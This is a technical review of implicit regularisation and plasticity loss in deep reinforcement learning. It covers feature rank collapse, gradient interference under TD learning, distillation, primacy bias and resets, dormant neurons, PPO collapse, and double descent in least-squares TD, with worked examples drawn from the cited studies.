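To connect successive rounds of fitting, Kumar and colleagues assume that each round minimises the squared fitting error plus $\lambda_k$ times the effective rank. They also assume that the network can represent every Bellman target. If the rewards and transitions add at most $c_j$ to the rank in round $j$, then

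$$\mathrm{srank}_k \le \mathrm{srank}_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\|Q_j-y_j\|}{\lambda_j},$$

where $y_j$ is the target. Near a fixed point, the target is almost the same as the previous prediction, and they show that $c_j$ is then zero. Any remaining fitting error therefore implies a lower rank.

The weak point of the theorem is its assumed penalty on rank. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the true implicit regulariser is unknown, so the theorem partly assumes the preference it is meant to explain. Large singular values can also grow faster without rank falling. In matrix factorisation from a small initialisation, this faster growth lets rank rise one step at a time as training fits more of the data. If each round fits its targets exactly, the bound does not guarantee that rank falls.

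They also tested a remedy, adding $\sigma_{\max}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2$ to the loss with a weight of 0.001. On the smaller offline Atari datasets, it improved DQN on all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%, and CQL on 11 of 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. In online training with frequent updates, it raised the median performance of Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. The penalty also limits the size of the largest features, so the gains may not be due to higher rank.

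### When rank predicts performance

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) was a larger follow-up that tested whether the link between rank and performance holds across training settings. It used offline data from bsuite (a collection of small diagnostic tasks), Atari and DeepMind Lab, whose three-dimensional tasks require memory. The Atari experiments included 12 learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$ and 128 combinations of other settings, each trained for 20 million updates. Some runs with smaller batches lasted 100 million updates.

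Higher feature rank correlated with higher return in experiments with one algorithm, a batch size of 32 and a narrow range of learning rates. Across the broader set of models and settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some low-rank networks matched the best returns from the narrower experiments, and some high-rank networks performed poorly.

The difference in score between high-rank and low-rank networks depended strongly on the activation function. Gulcehre and colleagues trained 256 configurations on each of two games and compared networks above and below the median rank. With ReLU units, the high-rank group's normalised score was higher by 1.15 on Gravitar and 0.09 on Asterix. With tanh units, the difference was 0.19 on Gravitar and close to zero on Asterix. Rank may not have caused even the ReLU differences, since a setting such as the learning rate can change both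 rank and score.

They also measured how individual settings affect rank, starting from a ReLU network on Asterix:

| Change in training | Change in final effective rank |
|---|---|
| Replace ReLU with tanh | +67.0 ± 7.1 |
| Lower the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 | −54.2 ± 7.5 |
| Refresh the target network every 200 updates instead of 2,500 | −15.2 ± 8.2 |
| Add sharpness-aware minimisation | −10.1 ± 8.3 |
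| Add CURL, an auxiliary loss that contrasts different observations | +8.1 ± 8.3 |
| Use 5% of the data | +5.1 ± 8.3 |

Training for a flat loss slightly lowered the feature rank. In a low-rank ReLU network trained on a small bsuite task, about 92% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were near zero, which Gulcehre and colleagues attribute to inactive units. A flat loss can therefore indicate lost capacity.

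Low rank also had different causes at different stages of training. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in offline DQN with ReLU units. Rank first drops within a handful of updates, sometimes below 10, without harming performance. It then rises as the agent learns more complex behaviour. In some long runs, rank collapses again, along with the agent's return, as many units become inactive. Low rank can therefore occur in a slow learner that is still in the first phase or a fast learner that has reached the third.

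Feature rank also collapsed without bootstrapping. Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate the recorded actions by supervised learning, lost rank at high learning rates, although Q-learning collapsed at lower ones. At the default settings, behaviour cloning kept a much higher rank than DQN but had lower returns. DQN was also more robust to shifted and rescaled images on six games. The difference in returns may not be due to the features alone, because the quality of the recorded behaviour limits imitation.

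Further experiments showed more clearly that rank and performance don't always change together. Gulcehre and colleagues trained an agent normally, froze its policy, and trained a copy further on data the frozen policy collected. With Q-learning, the copy's rank stayed level while its performance collapsed. With Monte-Carlo returns, its rank rose but its performance still fell, though usually by less. Likewise, a strong CURL loss prevented rank collapse on Atari but reduced returns.

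The evidence supports treating a severely low rank as a warning sign only in Q-learning with ReLU units, a fixed architecture and long training. Even then, rank was a better guide to the best learning rate after 2 million updates than after 20 million, when most of the ranks had collapsed. The evidence does not support using rank as a general measure of a value network's quality, or raising it as a reliable remedy.

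### Studies from 2024 to 2026

Later work mostly supports this narrower reading. *Adaptive Regularization of Representation Rank as an Implicit Constraint of Bellman Equation* (2024) argues that raising rank without limit can make the learned features too complex, and instead limits it with a constraint derived from the Bellman equation. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a new method kept a higher rank than its baseline during the period of training when its advantage was largest, though the paper notes that this does not establish causality.

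*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent counterexample. It reports 612 training runs of SAC and a related method, using very wide critics without normalisation. It measures rank as $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. For the singular values in the first example, this gives 2.4 instead of 3.

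On HalfCheetah with 16 updates per environment step, feature rank collapsed and more than three quarters of the critic's units became inactive, but returns kept rising and no runs diverged. The collapse may still have slowed learning, because periodically resetting the critic gave higher final returns in all six paired comparisons.

Bu and colleagues also tested early signs of divergence on Walker2d and Ant, where only some runs diverged. Early growth in the size of the Q-values predicted divergence with scores of 0.78 on Walker2d and 0.98 on Ant, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fall in rank after learning began scored 0.79 and 0.94. In a separate set of 24 diverging runs, rank departed from its baseline in 14, typically about 500 steps after the Q-values did. Falling rank can therefore help predict divergence, but its timing gives little reason to think it is the initial cause.

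A single rank computed over all states can also hide differences between them. *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) measured the rank of the derivatives of a robot's actions with respect to its observations, for walking policies trained with PPO. Two architectures had almost the same rank across all states, 9.77 and 9.85. But in one, the rank was 1.36 higher when most feet were off the ground than when most were on it, while in the other the difference was 0.11.

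### Interference between states

Interference is the effect of an update at one state on the predictions or loss at another. It directly shows whether learning at one state helps at another, which feature rank does not. Suppose a linear value function gives state A the features $(1,0)$ and state B the features $(0.8,0.6)$. An update at A that raises its value by 1 also raises the value of B by 0.8. This helps if both values were too low, and hurts if B's was already too high.

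Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure this with dot products of gradients. For a squared TD error with a fixed target,

$$\rho_{AB}=\delta_A\,\delta_B\;\nabla V(A)\cdot\nabla V(B).$$

Function interference is the last factor, $\nabla V(A)\cdot\nabla V(B)$, which is the neural tangent kernel and equals 0.8 in the example. If both TD errors are 1, the loss interference is also 0.8, and changing $\delta_B$ to −1 makes it −0.8. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls unintended changes at other states "churn" and traces them to the same kernel and the TD errors. Some interference is necessary for generalisation because, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes, a network with none cannot carry anything over to new states.

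Bengio and colleagues turned image classification into a game so that they could compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning on the same data. The agent first sees only an 8-by-8 window of an image. It can move the window to reveal more or guess the class, and the episode ends after a correct guess or 20 steps. The researchers used different images for training and testing. They trained value-based agents with Double DQN, policy-gradient agents with REINFORCE and ordinary classifiers, and added two regression datasets. They compared function interference with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance, across training sets and network sizes.

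| Training method | Correlation of interference with the generalisation gap |
|---|---|
| Classification | Strongly positive, above 0.9 |
| Policy gradient | Positive but weaker |
| Value-based reinforcement learning | Weakly negative |
| Regression | Weakly negative |

Low-interference networks generalised best in classification but tended to memorise in value-based learning. The reversal was clearer when Bengio and colleagues compared networks trained on the same, sufficiently large number of images. Ordinary regression showed a similar but less consistent pattern, so part of the difference may come from predicting numbers with a squared error, which value learning also does. The overall correlations also reflect dataset size, which by itself explained most of the generalisation gap.

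Their Atari experiments better isolate the effect of bootstrapping. When a network learned from a trained agent's Q-values or from Monte-Carlo returns, an update at one state usually reduced the TD loss at states up to about ten steps away. With Q-learning, this reduction was less than a tenth as large. They then used TD($\lambda$), whose targets range from one-step bootstrapping at $\lambda=0$ to Monte-Carlo returns at $\lambda=1$. On recordings from the same trained agent, the gradients of neighbouring states became more similar as $\lambda$ increased.

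One proposed reason is that bootstrapping makes neighbouring errors have opposite signs. Suppose there are no rewards, $\gamma=1$, and successive states have predicted values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each prediction is 1 below the next, so raising all of them moves each towards its current target. If the predictions are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors have the same size but alternating signs, so changing all the predictions in the same direction moves only half of them towards their targets. In DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, high interference combined with frequently changing error signs was associated with much lower scores.

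Bengio and colleagues derive how an update changes interference, but the result depends on network second derivatives whose signs they cannot determine without further assumptions. Their explanation of why interference falls during TD training therefore remains a hypothesis.

### Why TD networks might memorise

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) propose in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a network trained with TD learns the details of a value function before its overall shape. As in the earlier example of a ring of states, TD is slow to correct errors that vary little from one state to the next. When values are stored in a table, an error along an eigenvector of the transition matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda)t}$ under TD, while all errors shrink as $e^{-t}$ under Monte-Carlo regression.

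For example, suppose states A and B always lead to each other, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives none. With $\gamma=0.9$, their true values are 5.26 and 4.74. Starting from zero, TD has learned 85% of the difference between them by $t=1$ but only 10% of their average. Its estimates are 0.70 and 0.25, a ratio of almost 3 when the true ratio is 1.11. Monte-Carlo regression learns the difference and the average at the same rate, reaching 63% of both by $t=1$, so its estimates have the correct ratio throughout.

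The hypothesis is that fitting such uneven targets early has lasting effects on a network's features. To test this, Lyle and colleagues trained networks first on rapidly varying functions and then on a value function. The networks predicted poorly between the training states. Early targets can therefore affect later generalisation, though the chosen functions may vary more sharply than ordinary TD targets.

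Their second argument concerns the size of the training steps. Compared with continuous training, finite steps add a correction that includes a penalty on the squared norm of the loss gradient. (The published equation has the wrong sign for the correction, but the accompanying text treats this term as a penalty.) They argue that it discourages interference when TD errors vary sharply between states. Written out for a full batch, however, the squared norm is

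$$\Big\|\sum_i\delta_i\nabla V(s_i)\Big\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\delta_i\delta_j\,\nabla V(s_i)\cdot\nabla V(s_j).$$

Reducing it favours less gradient overlap between states whose errors have the same sign, but more overlap between states whose errors have opposite signs. Sharp variation in the errors can therefore favour either more or less overlap, so this argument does not establish a general bias towards memorisation.

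### Comparing TD and policy-gradient networks

To measure generalisation, Lyle and colleagues update a copy of the network on one transition at a time and record how the predictions change at many states. The changes from each update form one row of a matrix, whose approximate rank they call the update rank. The update rank is high for a lookup table, where each update affects only one state, and 1 for a model with a single adjustable constant.

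DQN agents trained on Atari games with frequent rewards had a higher update rank than untrained networks, so they generalised less between states. Agents trained with no rewards also used bootstrapped targets but kept a low update rank, so bootstrapping alone is not enough to produce memorisation. But removing rewards also removes the need to tell states apart by value, so the comparison does not show how much of the change comes from the order in which TD learns.

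They also compared two actor-critic methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. PPO's policy and value function share most of a network, while DAAC uses separate networks. Early in training, DAAC's value network had the highest update rank in every game. The policy networks had the lowest, although in some games they later overtook DAAC's value network. This fits the idea that value learning encourages weaker generalisation than policy-gradient training, at least early on. However, the measurements compare changes in different outputs, and a good policy often doesn't need to reflect differences in value that a critic has to represent.

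Findings of low feature rank and high update rank can both be true, although the first suggests too much sharing between states and the second too little. Feature rank describes only the last hidden layer, while an update changes every layer. The studies also covered different conditions, and rank collapse was most severe in long offline training. A value network could separate states strongly early in training and lose useful features later.

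Which states share features also matters. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained DQN and PPO to navigate a symmetrical maze. DQN gave similar features to states in equivalent positions, while PPO gave similar features to states that required the same action. SARSA learns values, as DQN does, but collects data with its current policy, as PPO does. It behaved like DQN, so the difference is more likely due to the learning objective than to how the agent collects data.

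In the same study, features learned on one of three Atari games usually helped DQN learn another, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. The evidence is limited to three runs per setting, but it shows that a value network can learn features that help on a new task. A higher update rank does not by itself mean worse features for every kind of generalisation.

### Distillation after training

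If early TD targets damage generalisation, a new network trained only on the finished agent's outputs should avoid the problem. Lyle and colleagues tested this form of distillation on four Atari games. They trained some new networks to reproduce a trained DQN's Q-values for all actions and others to imitate its actions. Both kinds chose actions more consistently than the DQN when the images contained noise or blended two observations. The imitating networks were the most robust, and they matched or nearly matched the DQN's score in three of the four games.

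On ProcGen, they distilled PPO policies trained on ten levels of each game into new networks and tested these on unseen levels. Test scores improved significantly in five games, including BigFish and BossFight, and the new networks' generalisation gap was consistently no larger than the original policies'.

Lyle and colleagues attribute the improvement to the absence of TD gradients and to targets that no longer change. This is plausible because the PPO teachers received TD-like gradients through the features their policy and value function shared. But the new networks also learned from a stored dataset and started with fresh weights, and the comparison does not separate these factors. Fresh weights alone are unlikely to be enough, since reinitialising the network between rounds in the grid world did not prevent rank collapse while the targets were still bootstrapped.

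Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* that it is still not entirely clear why distillation helps. Under certain assumptions, they proved a generalisation bound that supports distilling several policies and using as much data from the training environments as possible. In their experiments, an ensemble distilled on diverse data generalised significantly better than the original agent.

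## Experiments on changing data and loss of plasticity

A distilled network learns from the outputs of a finished agent, but that agent learned while its data and targets kept changing. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that even the true value function changes, because it depends on the policy. Theorems on implicit bias in supervised learning describe, at best, one phase of the agent's training.

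### Starting each phase from the last one's weights

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analyse a sequence of overparameterised linear regressions. Each starts from the weights that the previous one reached and ends, as usual, at the nearest exact solution. If the rows of $X_t$ are the inputs in phase $t$ and $y_t$ lists their labels, the weights after that phase are

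$$w_t = w_{t-1} + X_t^\dagger\,(y_t - X_t w_{t-1}).$$

Each phase corrects the error on its own data and leaves the weights unchanged in every direction perpendicular to its inputs. For example, suppose dataset A contains the input $(1,2)$ with label 1, dataset B contains the input $(1,0)$ with label 2, and the weights start at zero.

| Order | Weights after first dataset | Weights after second dataset | Prediction for $(0,1)$ |
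|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $(0.2,\ 0.4)$ | $(2,\ 0.4)$ | 0.4 |
| B, then A | $(2,\ 0)$ | $(1.8,\ -0.4)$ | −0.4 |

Both runs fit their latest dataset exactly, but their predictions for the new input have opposite signs. A model trained only on B would predict 0. The bias toward small weights has become a bias toward weights close to the previous solution.

As with fixed kernels, revisiting old data gradually removes the dependence on order. If some weights fit every dataset, repeated cycles from a zero start converge to the smallest such weights (the minimum-norm solution), here $(2,-0.5)$. Each cycle through A and B reduces the distance to this solution to a fifth of its previous value, which is the squared cosine of the angle between the two inputs. If the inputs were only six degrees apart, each cycle would reduce the distance by about 1%. Evron and colleagues prove an upper bound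 on the average error on old datasets that shrinks with more cycles, even when the weights approach the solution arbitrarily slowly. Low error on all stored data therefore does not show that training has reached the minimum-norm solution.

*Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (Jung, Cho and Yun, 2025) proves a counterpart for classification. If one linear classifier can separate the classes in all the datasets, training on them in cyclic or random order leads to the maximum-margin direction for the combined data. A replay buffer might similarly preserve an implicit bias from supervised learning, but only while the old data stay in the buffer and their targets stay compatible. Bootstrapping can give the same transition two different targets at different times, and no single set of weights can fit both.

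### The lasting cost to generalisation

Igl and colleagues tested whether changes to the data early in training still affect a deep network after long training on fixed data. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, altering the data for the first 1,000 passes and using the full, correct dataset for the next 1,500.

| Data during the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
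|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels, redrawn on every pass and gradually replaced by correct ones | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small share of the images, gradually extended to all | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks fitted the final data almost perfectly, so their test errors differed mainly because training reached different solutions. Adding images gradually increased test error the most, even though every label was correct throughout.

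Igl and colleagues propose that a network keeps using its old features if they are useful enough for the new data, even when better ones exist. To test this, they trained networks on a fixed altered dataset and then on the correct one. Between the two phases, they measured how well a new output layer could classify images using the existing features. Features that gave only about 30% accuracy hardly affected the final result, while those that gave about 60% clearly worsened it. Inactive neurons are an unlikely explanation, because networks with nearly useless early features recovered well.

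The same reasoning led to ITER, a method that periodically trains a fresh network to imitate the current agent and then continues with the new network. Adding ITER to PPO improved returns on unseen ProcGen levels. In the game Climber, returns improved on unseen levels but not on the training levels, as expected if the new network had learned better features for the same behaviour.

### Primacy bias and resets

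Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "primacy bias" for an agent's tendency to overfit its early experience in a way that damages later learning. In an extreme test, a SAC agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 transitions and made 100,000 updates on them before resuming ordinary training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

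In a second test, an agent making nine updates per environment step performed poorly, but a new agent that started with the first agent's replay buffer improved rapidly. The stored data were therefore good enough for a network with fresh weights to make progress. However, the new agent also collected its own data, so the test does not show that the weights caused the whole difference.

Nikishin and colleagues then periodically reinitialised some or all of an agent's layers while keeping the replay buffer. They tried this with SAC, SPR (an Atari agent that also learns to predict its own future features) and DrQ (which learns control from augmented images). The scores are interquartile means at the best settings found for each method. Atari scores are scaled so that 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is a human's.

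| Agent and tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last layer, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, 10 control tasks | All layers, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, 19 control tasks | Last 3 of 7, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The benefit depended strongly on how often the agent updated its networks. With one-step targets, SAC scored as follows:

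| Updates per environment step | 1 | 9 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without resets | 500 | 459 | 301 | 149 | 39 |
| With resets | 401 | 628 | 651 | 584 | 520 |

At one update per step, resetting network weights appears to have lowered the score, although the confidence intervals overlap. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the score. Emptying the replay buffer as well badly hurt performance, so the benefit came from training the new weights on old data.

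A reset discards early features, shrinks large weights and reactivates neurons all at once, so its success does not show what was wrong with the old weights. In some DrQ runs, resets also corrected value estimates that had diverged, a failure of TD learning that need not involve overfitting. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) partly separate these problems by training SAC on three control tasks with controlled amounts of noise. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and plasticity loss was strongest early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, however, TD instability was the main cause of failure.

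### Changing targets on fixed inputs

Plasticity is a network's ability to fit new targets after earlier training. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by training a copy of the network on a random new function $f$ for a fixed number of steps. If $\theta'$ denotes the weights at the end, the remaining error is

$$\mathbb{E}_f\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(g_{\theta'}(x)-f(x))^2\big],$$

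where $g$ is the network's output. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and changed the target function 30 times. The inputs stayed the same, but the smaller networks fitted each new function less well. Networks with about a million weights instead improved with practice. On Atari, three kinds of value-based agent became modestly worse at fitting random targets in most games.

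Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a cause inside the network. They score neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons by its average activation relative to the rest of the layer:

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac1H\sum_k\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}.$$

A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. If four neurons have average activations of 2, 1.9, 0.1 and 0, the last two are dormant at $\tau=0.1$ and only the last at $\tau=0$.

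Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons rose steadily in DQN agents. In image classification, the share fell with fixed labels but rose when they repeatedly shuffled the labels, jumping at each shuffle. When they then trained agents on a fixed Atari dataset, dormant neurons still accumulated with ordinary bootstrapped targets but became fewer with fixed random targets.

From this, Sokar and colleagues conclude that changing targets are the primary cause of dormancy and changing inputs are not a major factor. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Their experiments show that dormancy can grow without changing inputs, but none changed the inputs while holding the targets fixed. Igl and colleagues did this with their growing dataset, which had the largest effect on test error, but they did not count dormant neurons in that experiment.

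Constant targets can also reduce plasticity if they are large. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks on fixed inputs and fixed random targets shifted by a constant offset. The larger the offset, the worse the networks later learned new targets. In value learning with $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 100, so bootstrapping can produce large offsets as values grow. An experiment that only compares moving targets with fixed random ones may therefore fail to separate the effect of target change from that of target size.

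Plasticity loss also depends on how quickly the data changes. In the same study, re-randomising 1% of the labels at a time did little harm, while larger fractions caused a steeper decline, even though the total number of changed labels was the same. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) likewise finds that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. Experiments that shuffle all the labels at once may therefore overstate plasticity loss in an agent whose targets drift slowly.

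### Growing weights and smaller effective steps

Layer normalisation makes a network's output independent of the scale of the weights that feed into it. If those weights double, the predictions stay the same but the gradient halves. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, express the result as an effective step size,

$$\tilde\eta=\frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}\ \text{ for plain gradient steps},\qquad \tilde\eta=\frac{\eta}{\|w\|}\ \text{ for steps of fixed length}.$$

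Doubling the weights cuts the effective step to a quarter or a half. For Adam, the figure is closer to a half, since the size of its steps depends little on the size of the gradient.

To test whether this matters, they re-randomised the labels of CIFAR-10 images 500 times. In a network with layer normalisation, the weights grew, the gradients shrank and performance on later labels declined. Rescaling the weights to their original norm after each relabelling kept performance at the level of a freshly initialised network. This is the most specific test of any proposed mechanism, because rescaling changes neither the network's predictions nor the direction of its weights.

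The result does not directly apply to networks without normalisation, whose gradients grew to unstable values in the same experiment. A shrinking effective step can be helpful, because some parts of a value function require a small step, and preventing the step from shrinking can leave those parts poorly fitted.

### Inactive neurons and worsening curvature

Sokar and colleagues tested the role of inactive neurons with ReDo, which gives dormant neurons new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Recycling a completely inactive neuron this way leaves the network's current predictions unchanged, so ReDo is a more targeted test than resetting a whole layer. Across 17 Atari games with one update per step, ReDo scored higher than periodic resets or weight decay. Recycling random or highly active neurons instead caused performance to collapse, so new weights alone do not explain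 the gain.

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that suddenly relabelling the data could make the Adam optimiser diverge and disable most of a network's ReLU units. Adam divides its updates by an estimate of gradient size, and this estimate changes slowly. If a steady gradient suddenly becomes 100 times larger, then with default settings the updates are about 6.5 times their usual size after ten steps. Averaging the squared gradient over a shorter period and using a larger stabilising constant prevented the divergence.

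But networks can lose plasticity without inactive neurons. The same paper reports 128 DQN agents trained on image-classification tasks. In two of the three task types, the images appeared at random regardless of the agent's actions, so the targets changed while the distribution of inputs did not. Weight norm, feature rank, weight rank and the number of inactive units each correlated positively with plasticity in some settings and negatively in others. None of them can therefore fully explain plasticity loss, though each may contribute to it. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* gives one reason for the reversals. Inactive units pass back no gradient, which stops the weights from growing, so a badly damaged network can have a smaller weight norm than a healthy one.

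Curvature may capture several of these causes. In the 2023 paper, Lyle and colleagues compared gradient descent on a changing objective with a random walk that had the same starting weights and step length. They measured the Hessian for a new, random regression target. Its largest eigenvalues grew faster under gradient descent, and updates on different inputs began to conflict. Moving away from a carefully chosen initialisation therefore does not alone explain the decline in plasticity. In this experiment, gradient descent moved towards regions that were sharper for future tasks, whereas many accounts of supervised learning predict movement towards regions that are flatter for the current task.

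Later curvature studies focus on small eigenvalues. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) attributes loss of plasticity to a decline in the number of directions in which the training objective has useful curvature. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) finds that networks whose Hessian has a higher approximate rank tend to be more accurate on later tasks. Both accounts are compatible with rising sharpness. If the eigenvalues change from 1 and 0.1 to 10 and 0.01, the larger one limits gradient descent to steps a tenth as large, and the smaller one makes progress in its direction ten times slower even at the same step size. The evidence on rank is a correlation, though, and it was less clear on one image benchmark because later tasks were also harder.

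These mechanisms also affect one another. Larger weights tend to raise sharpness and can push units into ranges where they barely respond, as the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. Rescaling and ReDo provide better evidence for individual mechanisms than correlations do, but no comparable experiment changes only the curvature. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derived two causes of plasticity loss theoretically. One is a weakening of the gradient, for which the paper proposed a remedy.

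### Collapse in PPO

Similar damage can also occur in policy-gradient methods that don't use Q-learning. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, using separate networks for the policy and the value function. The policy's feature rank declined in five games and in seven of eight robot configurations. Performance collapsed in three games and three robot tasks.

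In the game Phoenix, the policy collapsed while the value network's rank was still high, so poor features in the value network did not cause the collapse, although that network still supplied part of the policy's training signal. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the value network collapsed first, and sharing layers between the two networks ruined the policy as well. More passes over each batch of experience made the damage appear sooner. After a full collapse, almost all the neurons in the policy's last layer were inactive, and the policy chose actions with the same probabilities in every state.

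PPO limits policy changes by ignoring the gradient from an action once its probability has moved too far in the favoured direction. Moalla and colleagues show why this limit fails when features collapse. Suppose a single feature equals 1 in state $x$ and 3 in state $y$, and two actions start with equal probability in both. PPO typically stops reinforcing an action once its probability has risen by 20%, here from 0.5 to 0.6. Updates at $x$ alone that raise the action's probability there to 0.6 also raise it to 0.77 at $y$. The limit does not prevent this because it applies only to each state's own updates.

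Moalla and colleagues then penalised changes in the inputs to the policy's last hidden layer between successive policies. This reduced the number of inactive neurons and prevented the performance collapse in Phoenix and NameThisGame, which supports the view that the features help cause the collapse. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of randomness in PPO's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Because PPO's inputs and training signals change together, we cannot tell from these experiments which change does more harm. But they show that an agent can lose plasticity without a maximum over actions or targets based on out-of-sample actions.

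### Implicit bias or optimisation failure

The CIFAR-10 results of Igl and colleagues fit the definition of implicit bias, because the networks had almost the same training error but performed differently on new images. A network that cannot fit its new targets in the time available is a different case, because implicit bias concerns which solution training reaches, and this network has not reached one. In the 2023 experiments of Lyle and colleagues, the loss on new targets fell more slowly after longer training but did not level off early at a high value. This is an optimisation failure that more steps might have overcome.

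An implicit bias can still cause this kind of failure. Two normalised networks with different weight norms can make identical predictions and still learn the next targets at different speeds. If training tends to reach the larger weights, it is biased towards one of two equally good solutions, and this bias matters only once the targets change. The targets may never change in ordinary regression, but in TD learning they change with every update of the target network.

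## Evidence from network size and explicit regularisation

Larger value networks often perform worse than smaller ones, as *TQL* (2026) reports. If implicit bias controlled capacity in value learning, as it is thought to in supervised learning, a larger network should do at least as well without any added constraint. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the worse performance to overfitting, plasticity loss and unstable optimisation. Of these, only overfitting would be direct evidence that implicit bias fails to control capacity.

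### Double descent in least-squares TD

Linear models allow a test that leaves optimisation out. Double descent is a pattern in which test error peaks where a model has just enough weights to fit its data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features*, looked for it in least-squares TD (LSTD), which solves TD's fixed-point equations directly. Their features are the outputs of $N$ ReLU units with random, fixed incoming weights. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared output weights, the solution is

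$$w = \big[\Phi^\top(\Phi-\gamma\Phi') + \lambda I\big]^{-1}\Phi^\top r ,$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ and $\Phi'$ are the features of the recorded states and next states, and $r$ lists the rewards. When features outnumber states and $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, $w$ approaches the solution that linear TD reaches from zero weights, provided that TD converges. The results for large $N$ therefore test the implicit bias of linear TD.

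The Bellman error over all states and the error in the values both peak when the number of features $N$ equals the number of distinct states in the data, not the number of transitions. In a taxi-driving task, 5,000 transitions covered 310 of the 356 states, and the peak appeared near 310 features. A repeat visit improves the estimate of a state's reward and successors but adds no new feature vector to fit. The Bellman error on the recorded transitions is already close to its minimum at this point and stays almost flat, so the peak is not visible in the training error.

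A simpler random matrix shows where the peak comes from. A 310-by-310 matrix of independent standard normal entries typically has a smallest singular value of about 0.06, while a 310-by-1,240 matrix has one of about 18. In ordinary regression, an exact fit multiplies each component of the labels by $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the corresponding singular value, so the square matrix can turn small errors into very large weights. The penalty changes this factor to $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, the factor for the smallest singular value falls roughly 300-fold for the square matrix but only 0.3% for the wide one. Brellmann and colleagues likewise find that in LSTD a larger penalty removes the peak, and that the penalty matters less as $N$ grows.

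The peak also requires unvisited states. In a synthetic process with 500 states, the peak shrank as the data covered more states and disappeared when the data covered all 500. Changing the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.99 made little difference. Since $\gamma=0$ is ordinary regression on the rewards, bootstrapping does not cause the peak.

Beyond the peak, extra features reduce the error with almost no explicit regularisation, as the supervised account predicts. But in this setting the features are fixed, the data come from the evaluated policy, and there are no gradient steps that could diverge. If large deep value networks fail, the cause probably involves something absent from LSTD.

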